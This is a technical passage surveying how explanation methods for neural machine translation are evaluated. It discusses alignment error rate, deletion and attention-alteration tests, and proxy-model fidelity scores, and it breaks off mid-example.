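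Attention, which looks like the weakest method so far, can outperform others when it is taken from a suitable layer. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) again used a German-English Transformer. Attention from the fifth of its six layers had an AER of 33.3%, better than gradient times input with SmoothGrad (36.4%) and prediction difference (38.1%). Attention averaged over all layers had an AER of 40.9%, worse than both. Differences between models matter too. Attention in the last layer had an AER of 53.4% for Ding and colleagues and 94.0% for Xintong Li and colleagues, both on German-English Transformers.

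Chen and colleagues also point out that earlier work picked the best attention layer by trying every layer on the test set. They propose choosing without human links, by training a model in each translation direction and taking the pair of layers whose links agree most. In their experiments, this method found the layers with the lowest AER.

The ranking can also depend on whether the methods explain human translations or the model's own. Xintong Li and colleagues had people align 200 of the model's own Chinese-English translations. On these, prediction difference had an AER of 20.4% and fast-align 25.2%, the reverse of their order on human translations. A third method, a small alignment model that takes the Transformer's internal vectors as input and was trained on fast-align's links, did worst with 29.8%, although it had done better than prediction difference on the human translations (38.9%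 against 41.8%). The order of the methods can be compared across the two sets of translations, but the percentages cannot, because the model's own translations tend to be more literal and easier to align. The order on the model's own translations is more relevant to someone who wants to know why a model wrote a particular word.

### Reading attention one step later

Chen and colleagues then lowered the AER of attention much further by reading the weights one step later. In the earlier example, the decoder chooses *but* at step 1. At step 2 it receives *but* as the latest word of the prefix and chooses *I*. The usual practice is to link *but* to a source word using the attention weights from step 1. Chen and colleagues used the weights from step 2, and the AER fell from 33.3% to 20.9% on German to English and from 36.9% to 28.1% on Chinese to English.

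Their explanation is that the decoder's vector at each step represents the word just fed in better than the next word to be produced. They tested this by training a small network to recover each of the two words from the vector. It identified the word just fed in more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the next word at most 83.5% of the time. The layers also seem to specialize, since layer 3 was best at attending to the source of the word just fed in, and layer 5 to the source of the next word. With the later reading, the AER was 20.9% in layer 3 and 81.5% in layer 6.

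This is a real improvement for aligning words. When Chen and colleagues used the links to insert dictionary translations during translation, BLEU rose from 33.7 with the usual reading to 34.3 with the later one. The weights at step 2 are a poor explanation of why the model wrote *but*, however, because the model computes them after it has chosen the word, so they can't have influenced the choice. In forced decoding, they would link *but* to its source even if the model had not favoured that word.

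Ferrando and Costa-jussà make a similar objection. In their German-English Transformer, the later reading lowered the AER from 47.7% to 29.8%, averaged over five training runs. They still used the ordinary reading for their analysis because, they argue, the later one shows how well the model matches a given word with its source but explains less about the output.

Their work also shows why a bad AER need not mean that attention is uninformative. In the best layer, 60.6% of the alignment errors were links to the tokens that close the source sentence. As with *gentlemen*, when the model attends to these tokens, it predicts the next word mostly from the prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà confirmed this by adding noise to either the source or the prefix and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. The closing token that received this attention was the end-of-sentence token in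 four of the five training runs and the full stop in the other.

They lowered the AER from 47.7% to 39.3% by setting the weights on the closing tokens to zero and using the highest remaining weight. The improvement shows that the model still attends somewhat to the matching source words. But the corrected map would link *gentlemen* to a German word and hide the evidence that the model relied little on the source to produce it. A researcher who chose between the two maps by AER would pick the corrected one.

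### Alignments and newer models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues' Transformer, for example, had 36.8 million parameters. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) examined mT5, a multilingual model pretrained on large amounts of text before being trained on translation. For English-German, its attention weights agreed better with fast-align's links when the weights were concentrated on few words. This result concerns agreement between two automatic systems, because fast-align supplied the reference.

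General-purpose language models usually have no separate encoder or cross-attention. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and the model attends to all of it. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system, built on the language model Gemma, that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. To find attention heads that follow the translation, the system's developers had GPT-5-mini align the words of example translations. They scored each head by how often its strongest weight fell on the aligned source word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. In 78 test cases, 17% of the attention from words in the draft translations went to source tokens and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, so a map of the source words alone would leave out most of the model's attention.

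Word alignments were used to choose which heads to keep, so they cannot serve as an independent test of those heads. Alignments produced by a language model may also contain errors. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a language model to align passages with a model's answers in another language, and a person checked 50 English-Chinese examples. One of the most common errors was linking the answering model's own commentary to the original passage, although the commentary did not translate any of it. Replacing the aligner with another language model changed only two of the 50 highest-ranked heads for Chinese, but both aligners could make this same error.

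Other recent work uses word alignments for practical tasks rather than to evaluate explanations. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* lists annotation projection as one of the main uses of alignment. This means copying labels, such as names of people and places, from a text to its translation. *TransAlign* (2025) uses the encoders of translation models for this purpose. Across 11 African languages, with translations from the model NLLB, it averaged 75.1 on the labelling task, compared with 73.7 and 69.2 for two other aligners. This is good evidence that the encoders hold information about which words correspond, but it does not show which of those words led a decoder to its choice.

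### The argument from alignment

The case for judging explanations by AER rests on a short argument:

1. The source word that people align with an output word caused the model to produce it.
2. A good explanation of an output word identifies its cause.
3. Therefore, a good explanation identifies the aligned source word.

The first premise fails most plainly for words that have no counterpart in the source. Xintong Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence that their model translated as *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*. Chinese has no articles, so the human alignment leaves *a* without a link. For *a*, prediction difference scored the word for *navigator* highest among the source words, which counts as an error. But English needs an article before a singular noun like *navigator*, so the Chinese word may well have contributed more than any other source word to the prediction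 of *a*. The word *is*, in the prefix, contributed even more. The 2020 study by Li, Liu and colleagues, which compared AER with their fidelity score, measured how common such unaligned words are.

Words that depend on the prefix are a wider problem, because many of them do have a counterpart in the source. In the same sentence, the Chinese character for *He* usually means "and", and the model used *Zheng*, which it had already written, to recognise the character as part of a name. In the speech that begins *ladies and gentlemen*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the model relied heavily on *begin* when it produced *by*, and on *thanking* when it produced *for*. A human aligner looks for a match to each of these words in the source sentence, although much of the cause is in the translation.

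Xintong Li and colleagues measured how much this affects AER. They called a target word source-driven if removing a source word caused the largest drop in its probability, and prefix-driven if removing a word of the prefix did. About 70% of the words were source-driven. For German-English, prediction difference had an AER of 33.9% on source-driven words and 65.2% on prefix-driven ones. Fast-align also did worse on the prefix-driven words, with 38.5% against 22.6%, so part of the gap must come from words that are hard to align by any method, but the gap for prediction difference was about twice as large. The split relies on prediction difference, so this evidence is not fully independent, though the noise experiments of Ferrando and Costa-jussà support the same conclusion.

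Encoder vectors cause a different problem. Each one also contains information from the other words, so the decoder may get what it needs about *Haus* from the position next to it, and the attention map will then show a link to the wrong word. Methods that change the input embeddings or differentiate with respect to them avoid this problem, since each score belongs to a source word. But they can still give high scores to words that influence the translation but that no annotator would align. For a verb, the alignment contains only the verb itself, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* notes that a model translating it may also attend to its subject and object, because these can determine which meaning the verb has.

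A word can also influence a translation by making it less likely. In one of the German sentences that Ding and colleagues examined, the human translator had left out *nur* ("only"). The gradient norm gave *nur* a high score for the English word *should*, and gradient times input gave it a large negative one. Ding and colleagues prefer the second result because people align only words that support each other. That is a good reason if the aim is to find translations, but if the aim is to find out what affected the probability of *should*, both scores correctly show that *nur* mattered.

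The first premise also assumes that the model translates correctly. Xintong Li and colleagues found that, for German-English, the model's preferred word differed from the human translator's for 23.6% of the words that prediction difference linked correctly and 35.6% of those it linked wrongly. They take this to mean that alignment errors lead to translation errors. If so, some of the wrong links accurately show that the model was using the wrong word, yet they still raise the explanation's AER. Unusual or free translations could also produce the correlation, since they are hard to predict and to align.

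The second premise is close to the definition of faithfulness if "its cause" can refer to several words at once, but the conversion to links keeps only one of them. Even if both premises held, they would show only that good explanations match the alignment, not that a map with a low AER is a good explanation. Fast-align, which doesn't use the translation model, had a lower AER than every method that Ding and colleagues applied to the Transformer. The later reading of attention matches human links even better, but it uses weights that the model computes after it has chosen the word.

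### The case for keeping the test

Ferrando defends alignment as a common framework for comparing attribution methods. Both tasks involve identifying which source words matter for a target word, and the human links provide a shared reference. The test also requires few resources. The German-English set has only 508 sentence pairs, the data are public, and nobody has to train another model or recruit new annotators. The shared data let Chen and colleagues compare statistical aligners, gradients, prediction difference and several kinds of attention in one table.

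These are good reasons to use AER to check plausibility, which human links can measure. In some applications, plausibility is also what the user needs. A translator who clicks on an English word to find the German word it translates wants the human link and doesn't need to know whether the model relied on the prefix.

AER can sometimes reveal a poor attribution method too. On the Transformer of Ding and colleagues, plain gradient times input had an AER of 77.7%, and SmoothGrad reduced it to 36.4% on the same sentences. The model was the same, so the way it translates can't explain the difference. In one German-English example, the plain gradient gave *wir* a very low score for *we*, while SmoothGrad gave it the highest score of any source word. A competent model would be unlikely to produce *we* with so little help from *wir*. This check is most convincing for source-driven words in the model's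 own translations, where the aligned word is a likely cause.

Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for gradient-based explanations. They could not tell how much of the remaining error came from the model, the method or the ambiguity of alignment. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as checking whether the explanation of a verb form identifies the subject the verb agrees with. Annotators would hardly disagree about the subject, but the right answer would still come from a rule of grammar, and the model might have used some other clue.

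## Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, researchers remove or replace the words that the explanation ranks highest, run the model again and measure how far the probability of one output word falls or, for whole translations, how far BLEU falls. The test needs neither human-annotated word alignments nor grammar rules. Removing any words does some damage, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of words at random.

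### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind for text classifiers. They also work for a translation model if the next word takes the place of the class. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and r the set of words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

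sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

At step 4 of the German example, the model gave *believe* a probability of 0.684. The table compares two explanations that each select two source words. The probabilities after removing those words, with the prefix *but I also* left in place, are made up.

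| Selected words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ich, glaube | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.634 | 0.084 |
| aber, auch | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.074 | 0.664 |

The first explanation is better on both measures, but the measures can disagree. In the earlier three-word example, one plural marker produces nearly the full score on its own, but removing it does not change the score.

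Attribution scores do not determine how many words to select, so DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. They also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for random rankings, which can change how a result is interpreted. On a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the 0.081 of a random ranking. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487.

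### Removing source words and measuring BLEU

He and colleagues applied the test to whole translations. They used integrated gradients to compute a map for each sentence and added up each source word's scores across all the output words. They then perturbed one to five of the top-ranked source words, translated the sentence again and measured BLEU.

He and colleagues compared integrated gradients with attention and with three simple ways of choosing words. One chose content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. Another chose the words most frequent in the training data, leaving out the top 50 because these were mostly punctuation and function words. The last chose words at random. They also used attention as a substitute instead of testing an earlier method that perturbs the input. They considered that method complicated to implement, and its scores closely resemble attention.

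To make sure that the result did not depend on one way of removing words, they tried three:

- Deletion takes the word out and closes the gap.
- Masking replaces the word's embedding with zeros and keeps its place.
- Replacement puts in another word of the same part of speech, so the sentence stays grammatical but stops making sense.

Deletion damaged Chinese-English translations the most, followed by masking and then replacement. The words chosen by integrated gradients did the most damage under all three. With five words perturbed, BLEU was more than 4 points lower than with random choices and around 1 point lower than with attention. Choosing content or frequent words did only slightly more damage than choosing at random, and choosing frequent words was even less effective under masking. The weak result for content words is consistent with the integrated gradients scores, which gave them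 59.5% of the total importance, close to their 57.9% share of the Chinese words.

He et al. then used masking to test Transformers on Chinese-English, English-French and English-Japanese in both directions, and an older recurrent model on Chinese-English. Integrated gradients did best in every test, and random choice did worst. Masking the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered Chinese-English BLEU by 55% for the Transformer, which would take a score of 24 to about 11, and by 64% for the recurrent model.

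This is good evidence that integrated gradients finds source words that matter to the translation as a whole. It is weaker evidence for the individual scores in an attribution map, because the test uses only the total of each row. A map could attribute *but*, rather than *believe*, to *glaube*, and the total for *glaube* would be the same.

BLEU also gives more weight to some source words than to others. If a Chinese word corresponds to two or more English words, losing it can remove several matches with the reference translation. Such words made up 8.7% of the Chinese text but received 14.6% of the importance. This weighting is reasonable for finding the source words whose loss most damages a translation, but explaining why the model wrote a particular word requires a test based on that word's probability.

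### Altering the attention weights

Attention weights allow a more direct test because the model uses them in its computation. A researcher can change the weights without changing the input sentence and see whether the model still chooses the same word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) did this with a German-English LSTM in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. They changed the weights separately at each step, so a change at one step could not affect later words.

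Three of the alterations to the attention weights contradict the original explanation. They shuffle the weights so that a different position has the highest one, make all the weights equal, or remove the highest weight. Other alterations keep the highest weight in place or remove all information from attention. The table shows how often the model still produced the same word.

| Alteration | Function words | Content words |
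|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest weight | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the highest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest weight, spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |

Function words, such as *the* and *of*, make up 68% of the output. About 53% of all output words therefore stayed the same under at least one of the alterations that contradicted the original weights. The true share may be higher, since Moradi and colleagues tried only three kinds of contradictory alteration.

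They argue that a decision should not have several contradictory justifications, and conclude that attention weights alone cannot reliably explain a translation. In one example, the model translated *verfügbar* as *accessible* while attending mostly to *verfügbar*. It still produced *accessible* when they moved most of the attention to *alle* and left none on *verfügbar*.

The unchanged output shows that the model did not need the attention on *verfügbar* at that step, but it may still have needed the word. *Alle* comes directly before *verfügbar*, and this encoder reads in both directions, so the vector at *alle* may well have carried enough information about *verfügbar*. The prefix may have supplied the rest. Two sources of evidence can each be enough to produce the same output, and an explanation that names the one the model used is not wrong just because the other would also have been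 enough.

Counting unchanged words also misses smaller effects. If an alteration lowered the probability of *accessible* from 90% to 40% but it remained the most probable word, it would count as unchanged.

For content words, I would read the table as fairly favourable to attention.

 

Removing the highest attention weight, which resembles a comprehensiveness test, changed 85% of the content words. Keeping only that weight, which resembles a sufficiency test, preserved 83% of them. The position with the most attention was therefore usually both necessary and sufficient. Attention did much worse on function words, which depend more on the prefix. It was especially unreliable for the end-of-sentence symbol, which stayed the same under at least one contradictory alteration 94% of the time. Attention weights are therefore unlikely to show why a model stops too early and leaves part of the source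 untranslated.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the faithfulness of a model's attention as the share of output words that change under all three contradictory alterations. They then tried to raise this share by continuing to train the model after ordinary training, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded it for giving its original word a low probability whenever they altered the attention.

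| | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% |
| German to English | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |

The increase is weak evidence by itself because the training rewarded almost exactly what the score measures. A model could learn to abandon its first choice whenever the weights look unusual. But training on one alteration also helped with the others. A Czech-English model trained only on shuffled weights changed 97% of its function words when the weights were equal, compared with 48% before that training. BLEU also rose, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German-English, so the extra training did not reduce translation quality.

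Another training objective, which concentrated attention on fewer words, did not have the same effect. It roughly halved the spread of the weights, but the share of Czech-English content words that passed fell from 78% to 73%. These models relied on the peak in each column of the attention map no more than before, although a map with one clear peak per column looks more decisive.

Both studies used LSTMs with a single set of attention weights. The 2021 paper left Transformers to future work because their many attention heads may differ in faithfulness. Larger models were expected to score worse, since a stronger decoder can predict more words from the prefix.

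### Sentences with holes

In a perturbation test, a word is removed from the input and counted as important if the output changes. The usual objection is that a sentence with a missing word is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the input is strange, regardless of what the word contributed.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this version of the objection is too simple. For a given trained model, the change to the input must have caused the drop in probability, because the researcher changed nothing else. A model that had seen such inputs in training might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model.

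They object that the size of the drop depends partly on factors other than what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to reflect. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, and tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in the training data. Every importance score is the probability for the real word minus the probability for the mask symbol. The model learned nothing about the mask symbol, so its response to it depends largely on accidents such as the random initial values of its parameters.

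Language models can make odd predictions when their input is incomplete. When Vafa, Blei and colleagues (*Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, 2021) gave GPT-2 only the word *the*, placed somewhere other than the start of the text, the model's top prediction for the next word was another *the*.

Comparing the result with random removal helps, since random removal also leaves gaps in the sentence. But removing some words makes a sentence more unnatural than removing others. *She sang beautifully* is still a normal sentence without *beautifully*, but not without *sang*. A method that ranks verbs first could therefore beat random removal partly because it produces more ungrammatical sentences.

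Replacing a word with a natural substitute avoids the gap left by deleting it or setting its vector to zero. Integrated gradients still performed best when He and colleagues replaced words with others of the same part of speech, so its lead did not depend on gaps or zero vectors. However, a substitute has its own meaning. If *Hund* replaces *Haus*, the model should output *dog*, and BLEU falls because of the new word as well as the missing one. Averaging over many substitutes reduces this effect but requires more runs of the model.

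Training can also make incomplete inputs familiar to a model. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Across six classification data sets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their models, including a German-English Transformer, with random words left out and found no loss in performance on complete inputs.

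A perturbation test on a retrained model is easier to interpret, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original. That is fine for someone who plans to use the retrained model, but someone investigating a system already in use has to assume that the original relies on the same words. The difference between the original model and the one tested is greater for ROAR, an earlier method that trains new models on data without the top-ranked features. According to Hase and colleagues, ROAR can evaluate only large sets of explanations together, not the explanation of a single prediction.

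### Words that cover for each other

An unchanged output is also ambiguous, since another word may supply the same information as the one removed. He and colleagues saw signs of this when they found that the effect of masking one source word poorly predicted the effect of masking several. They compared integrated gradients with erasure, which masks each word separately and scores it by the change in BLEU. They then masked the words each method scored highest. Erasure's choices did more damage to the translations than those of integrated gradients when they masked one word, but less when they masked two or more, even though erasure had used the reference translations to compute its scores.

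Testing groups of words would address this, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and over a million possible groups. Greedy rationalization, a method from Vafa and colleagues, avoids most of these tests by building a single group one word at a time. It starts with the context word that gives the output word the highest probability, then keeps adding whichever word raises that probability most until the output word is the model's top choice. If two words carry the same information, the group usually includes only one of them, so the method finds a short list of words that are enough to produce the output word but may leave out others that mattered.

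The method was tested on the fine-tuned German-English model with a task that has a known answer. After 1,000 sentences were translated, random pairs of source sentences were joined, and so were their translations. The first translation in each pair came from the first source sentence alone, so its explanation should not include words from the second source sentence, and the same holds in reverse. For the other methods, words were added in order of their scores until the model predicted the right word. The table gives the average number of words from the wrong sentence in each explanation.

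| Method | Wrong source words | Wrong prefix words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 6.25 | 5.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Integrated gradients did worse than attention on the source side, whereas He and colleagues found the opposite. Their test used row totals and BLEU, while this one examined each output word separately, on a model trained differently.

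Each translation came from its own sentence, but the model that Vafa and colleagues explained read both sentences, so the known answer is correct only if the other sentence did not influence the prediction. If it did, a faithful explanation should include words from it, and the test would count those words as errors. This seems unlikely to account for six wrong words per explanation, but it could matter for differences of a few tenths of a word.

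### Tests that favour their own method

The comparison also favours greedy rationalization because the method stops as soon as it meets the test's condition. On a separate set of human-aligned sentences, it needed 4.9 source words on average, while the other methods needed at least 10.2. A longer list has more chances to include a wrong word. When Vafa and colleagues instead counted explanations with at least one wrong source word, the share was 9% for greedy rationalization and 6% for the gradient norm.

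The same problem affects any deletion test that includes a deletion-based method. Prediction difference ranks words by how much the probability falls when each one is removed. No method can beat it on a test that removes the top-ranked word in the same way and measures the same fall. Such a result confirms only that the method computes what its formula describes. In the experiments of DeYoung and colleagues, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of seven data sets. LIME removes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results, so its explanations are based on the same kind of input that the test uses.

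Hase and colleagues went further and searched directly for the words that gave the best score. Of the methods they tested, which included integrated gradients and LIME, only one of their own search methods consistently beat random search across all six data sets when given the same amount of compute. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency were exactly what people meant by a good explanation, there would be little reason to use anything but search. Otherwise, a method that optimizes these scores needs a different kind of test.

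Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, proposed a test that removes no words. They built it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper does not show that the test works for translation models.

The test gives a multilingual classifier the same example in English and in another language. An attribution method scores the words of both versions, and a word aligner matches the words across the two versions. If *8pm* corresponds to *20 Uhr*, the test adds the scores of the two German words and compares the sum with the score of *8pm*. The result is the average rank correlation between the English scores and those of the other language. The translations are ordinary sentences, so the model never receives an input with words removed.

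Perturbation-based methods did much worse on this test. The table compares the gradient norm with Shapley value sampling, which averages the effect of adding a word to many random selections of other words. Both explain the model's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the correct answer.

| | Comprehensiveness | Cross-lingual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.301 | 0.567 |
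| Shapley value sampling | 0.311 | 0.274 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that unnatural inputs give perturbation-based methods an unfair advantage in deletion tests. They add that deletion tests barely separate the methods, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for their own test. These figures are hard to compare because the deletion tests measure a fall in probability, which has a different scale from the correlation used in their test.

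The cross-lingual test assumes that a model reasons similarly about a sentence and its translation, and it rewards consistency even when the scores have little to do with the prediction. Layer activation, which measures how strongly a layer of the network responds at each word, ranked second with a correlation of 0.697. Its scores were the same whether Zaman and Belinkov used it to explain the top prediction or the loss, because its formula contains neither. A method can therefore do well on this test by giving matching words similar scores in every language, without identifying which words led to the prediction.

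## Training a proxy model on the selected words

A perturbation test gives the translation model sentences with missing words, though the model was trained only on complete ones. Li and colleagues instead train a second model, the proxy, on incomplete input. The proxy receives only the words that an attribution method scored highest and predicts the word that the translation model produced. If it predicts well, the selected words hold much of the information behind that output, and the attribution method gets a good fidelity score.

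### How the score works

The translation model first reads a context c whose prefix comes from the human translation. Its most probable next word is f(c). The attribution method then scores every word of the context for its contribution to f(c). The k source words and the k prefix words with the highest scores form the selection W(c). At step 4 of the German example, a method with k = 1 might select *glaube* and *also*, which gives the proxy this training example:

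(glaube, also) → believe

The correct answer is always the model's own word, even where the human translator wrote something else, because the proxy has to imitate the model, mistakes included. The score is

min over Q and θ of −E[log Q(f(c) | W(c); θ)]

where Q is the design of the proxy network, θ stands for its parameters and E is the average over all contexts. Lower is better. The definition takes the minimum over every possible proxy because a badly built one would make good explanations look bad.

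If the proxies were unrestricted, the best one would give each word the probability that the model chooses it after a given selection. The score would then be the conditional entropy of f(c) given W(c), which is the uncertainty that remains about the model's word when only the words selected by the method are known.

Nobody can search all possible proxies or average over all possible contexts, so Li and colleagues approximate both. They train three kinds of network on the words selected from a training corpus and test each on held-out sentences. The feedforward proxy has three layers and treats the words as an unordered bag. The recurrent proxy uses a bidirectional LSTM, and the self-attention proxy uses the same mechanism as a Transformer. The final score is the lowest perplexity among the three.

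### Results, and why the original model cannot be its own proxy

The main experiment used a small two-layer German-English Transformer trained on 167,000 sentence pairs. With k = 1, each prediction used only one source word and one prefix word. For the last row, Li and colleagues trained no proxy and instead gave the original model the same two words with everything else masked.

| Perplexity | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times input |
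|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward proxy | 5.8 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 131.2 |
| Recurrent proxy | 5.7 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 126.7 |
| Self-attention proxy | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| Original model, masked | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy typically gave the model's word a probability of about 18%, which is high for a prediction from only two words. The figure is about 7% for attention and under 1% for gradient times input. The three proxies give very similar results, so the choice of network hardly matters here.

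The masked model did far worse with the same words. Its target vocabulary had 8,876 entries, so assigning them equal probabilities would have given a perplexity of 8,876. With the words selected by gradient times input, its perplexity was even higher, so it must have put most of its probability on wrong words. Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between the full contexts the model had in training and the two words it received in the test.

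An experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports this diagnosis. They trained models on strings of 17 random binary digits followed by an equals sign and whichever digit was in the majority. A few of the digits leave the majority uncertain, but a model with ordinary training made overconfident predictions from them. A model trained with random digits left out gave suitably cautious probabilities. Both models did equally well on complete strings, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

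The masked model also ranked the methods less reliably. On Chinese-English data, Li and colleagues drew a thousand random samples of the test set and checked how often the ranking stayed the same. With samples of 1% of the test set, the masked model kept its ranking 53.0% of the time and the proxies at least 97.1%. The proxies kept theirs every time once the samples reached 5%, while the masked model reached only 75.4% even with samples as large as the test set. The proxies' stability rules out luck in the choice of test sentences as the reason for their ranking, but a biased measure could be just as stable.

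The order of the four methods was the same on all six data sets. The small ones (IWSLT) and the large ones (WMT) take their names from two translation conferences. The large ones contain between 4.5 and 40.8 million sentence pairs, and computing attributions for all of them would have been too expensive, so the proxies learned from samples of 1 million. Doubling the sample for Chinese-English made no significant difference. These are the perplexities of the self-attention proxy for Transformers:

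| Data | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT German-English | 5.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 119.5 |
| IWSLT Chinese-English | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
| IWSLT French-English | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| WMT German-English | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| WMT Chinese-English | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| WMT French-English | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

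The methods ranked in the same order with LSTM translation models, except that attention could not be compared because these models have no attention over the prefix. For German-English, the perplexities were 6.5 for prediction difference, 8.1 for gradient norm and 154.9 for gradient times input.

Larger values of k did not change the ranking of the methods either. Every method's perplexity fell as k grew, but for all except gradient times input the gains were smaller after k = 2. Small values of k distinguish the methods better, because all methods select the same words once k covers the whole context.

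Li and colleagues also applied the German-English proxies to translations the model had written entirely by itself. The perplexities were slightly lower, ranging from 4.7 for prediction difference to 115.0 for gradient times input. The researchers suspect that the model produces more frequent words when writing freely, and these are easier to predict. When the proxies had to predict the human translator's word instead, the perplexity for prediction difference rose to 23.3. Some of that increase is expected, because the proxies had learned to imitate the model, not the translator.

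Gradient times input ranked last, but Li and colleagues computed it without SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy inputs and had cut the method's alignment error rate by more than half in the experiments of Ding and colleagues. Its rank is therefore little evidence about how the smoothed version would perform. Three of the people who developed the fidelity score had also worked on the 2019 paper by Xintong Li and colleagues that proposed prediction difference, the top-ranked method. This is not evidence of a fault, but an independent replication would be useful.

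### Comparison with alignment error rate

Li and colleagues proposed the score partly because AER, which measures mismatch with human word links, skips target words that annotators left unlinked, for example *as a result of* in one of their translations from Chinese. A fidelity score can still cover these words, because the model had to predict them from something. Unlinked words made up 7.8%, 4.7% and 9.2% of the total in the three test sets with human links, in the order of the rows below.

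| AER in per cent | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT Chinese-English | 50.6 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| WMT Chinese-English | 32.7 | 49.3 | 42.1 | 79.2 |
| WMT German-English | 34.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 73.5 |

Prediction difference is best and gradient times input worst on both measures. The middle of the ranking differs on WMT Chinese-English, where attention's AER is 7.2 points better than gradient norm's, but its perplexity is worse, at 27.3 compared with 16.5.

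Unaligned words are unlikely to be the main reason, since this test set has the smallest share of them. The prefix seems a more likely reason. Each selection contains a prefix word, and gradient norm may pick more informative prefix words than attention does, which AER does not measure. Li and colleagues could have checked this by training proxies on the source word alone.

They regard the fidelity score as more objective and point out that it ranks the methods the same way on all three tasks, whereas the ranking by AER depends on the task. This consistency is a weak argument, though, because the relative quality of the methods may differ between models, in which case a good measure should rank them differently.

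### What a low perplexity leaves open

The translation model affects the score because it supplies the answers the proxy is trained to predict and because the attribution method uses it to compute attribution scores. How the translation model combined the selected words does not affect the score, since the proxy can combine them differently.

Suppose a model translates *zwei Häuser* as *two houses* and takes the plural entirely from *zwei*. An explanation of *houses* might select only *Häuser*. Because *Häuser* is also plural, it gives the proxy both the noun and the number. The proxy then predicts *houses* easily, and the explanation scores well even though it omits *zwei*. A high score therefore shows that the selected words are enough to predict the model's choice, but not that the model based its choice on them.

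An attribution method could score well without using the translation model's internals. Fast-align could link the model's word to a source word, and a fixed rule could add the latest word of the prefix. The proxy would then have a word to translate and a neighbouring word to fit it to, which is probably enough for a fairly low perplexity. Li and colleagues compare their selections with the word-for-word rules of older statistical translation systems, with the prefix word serving as a language model. Scores for fast-align and for randomly chosen words would have shown how much of the 5.5 depends on reading the translation model, but the comparison of methods includes neither.

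The score also depends on how regular the selections are. Li and colleagues treated each selection and its answer as a rule and counted the distinct rules in the German-English training data. Prediction difference produced 1.62 million rules, about 77% of which occurred only once, while gradient times input produced 2.62 million, 90% of which occurred only once. They suggest that this may be why prediction difference does better, since a proxy learns more from recurring patterns. If a model sometimes relies on an unusual word for an unusual reason, a faithful explanation will select that word, but the proxy will have had no chance to learn what it means. A less faithful explanation that selects the usual word could therefore get a lower perplexity.

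### When the selection gives away the answer

A more serious problem is that the words are selected after f(c), the word the proxy has to predict, has been computed. The attribution method scores words for f(c), so the selection can depend on it, and the proxy may learn to recover f(c) from which words were selected.

Take a made-up corpus in which every sentence opens with *ich glaube aber auch*. Half the sentences continue with *fest* ("firmly") and the other half with *eher* ("rather"). After *but I also*, the model writes *believe* if the source has *fest* and *think* if it has *eher*. Three attribution methods each select one source word, and all of them select *also* from the prefix:

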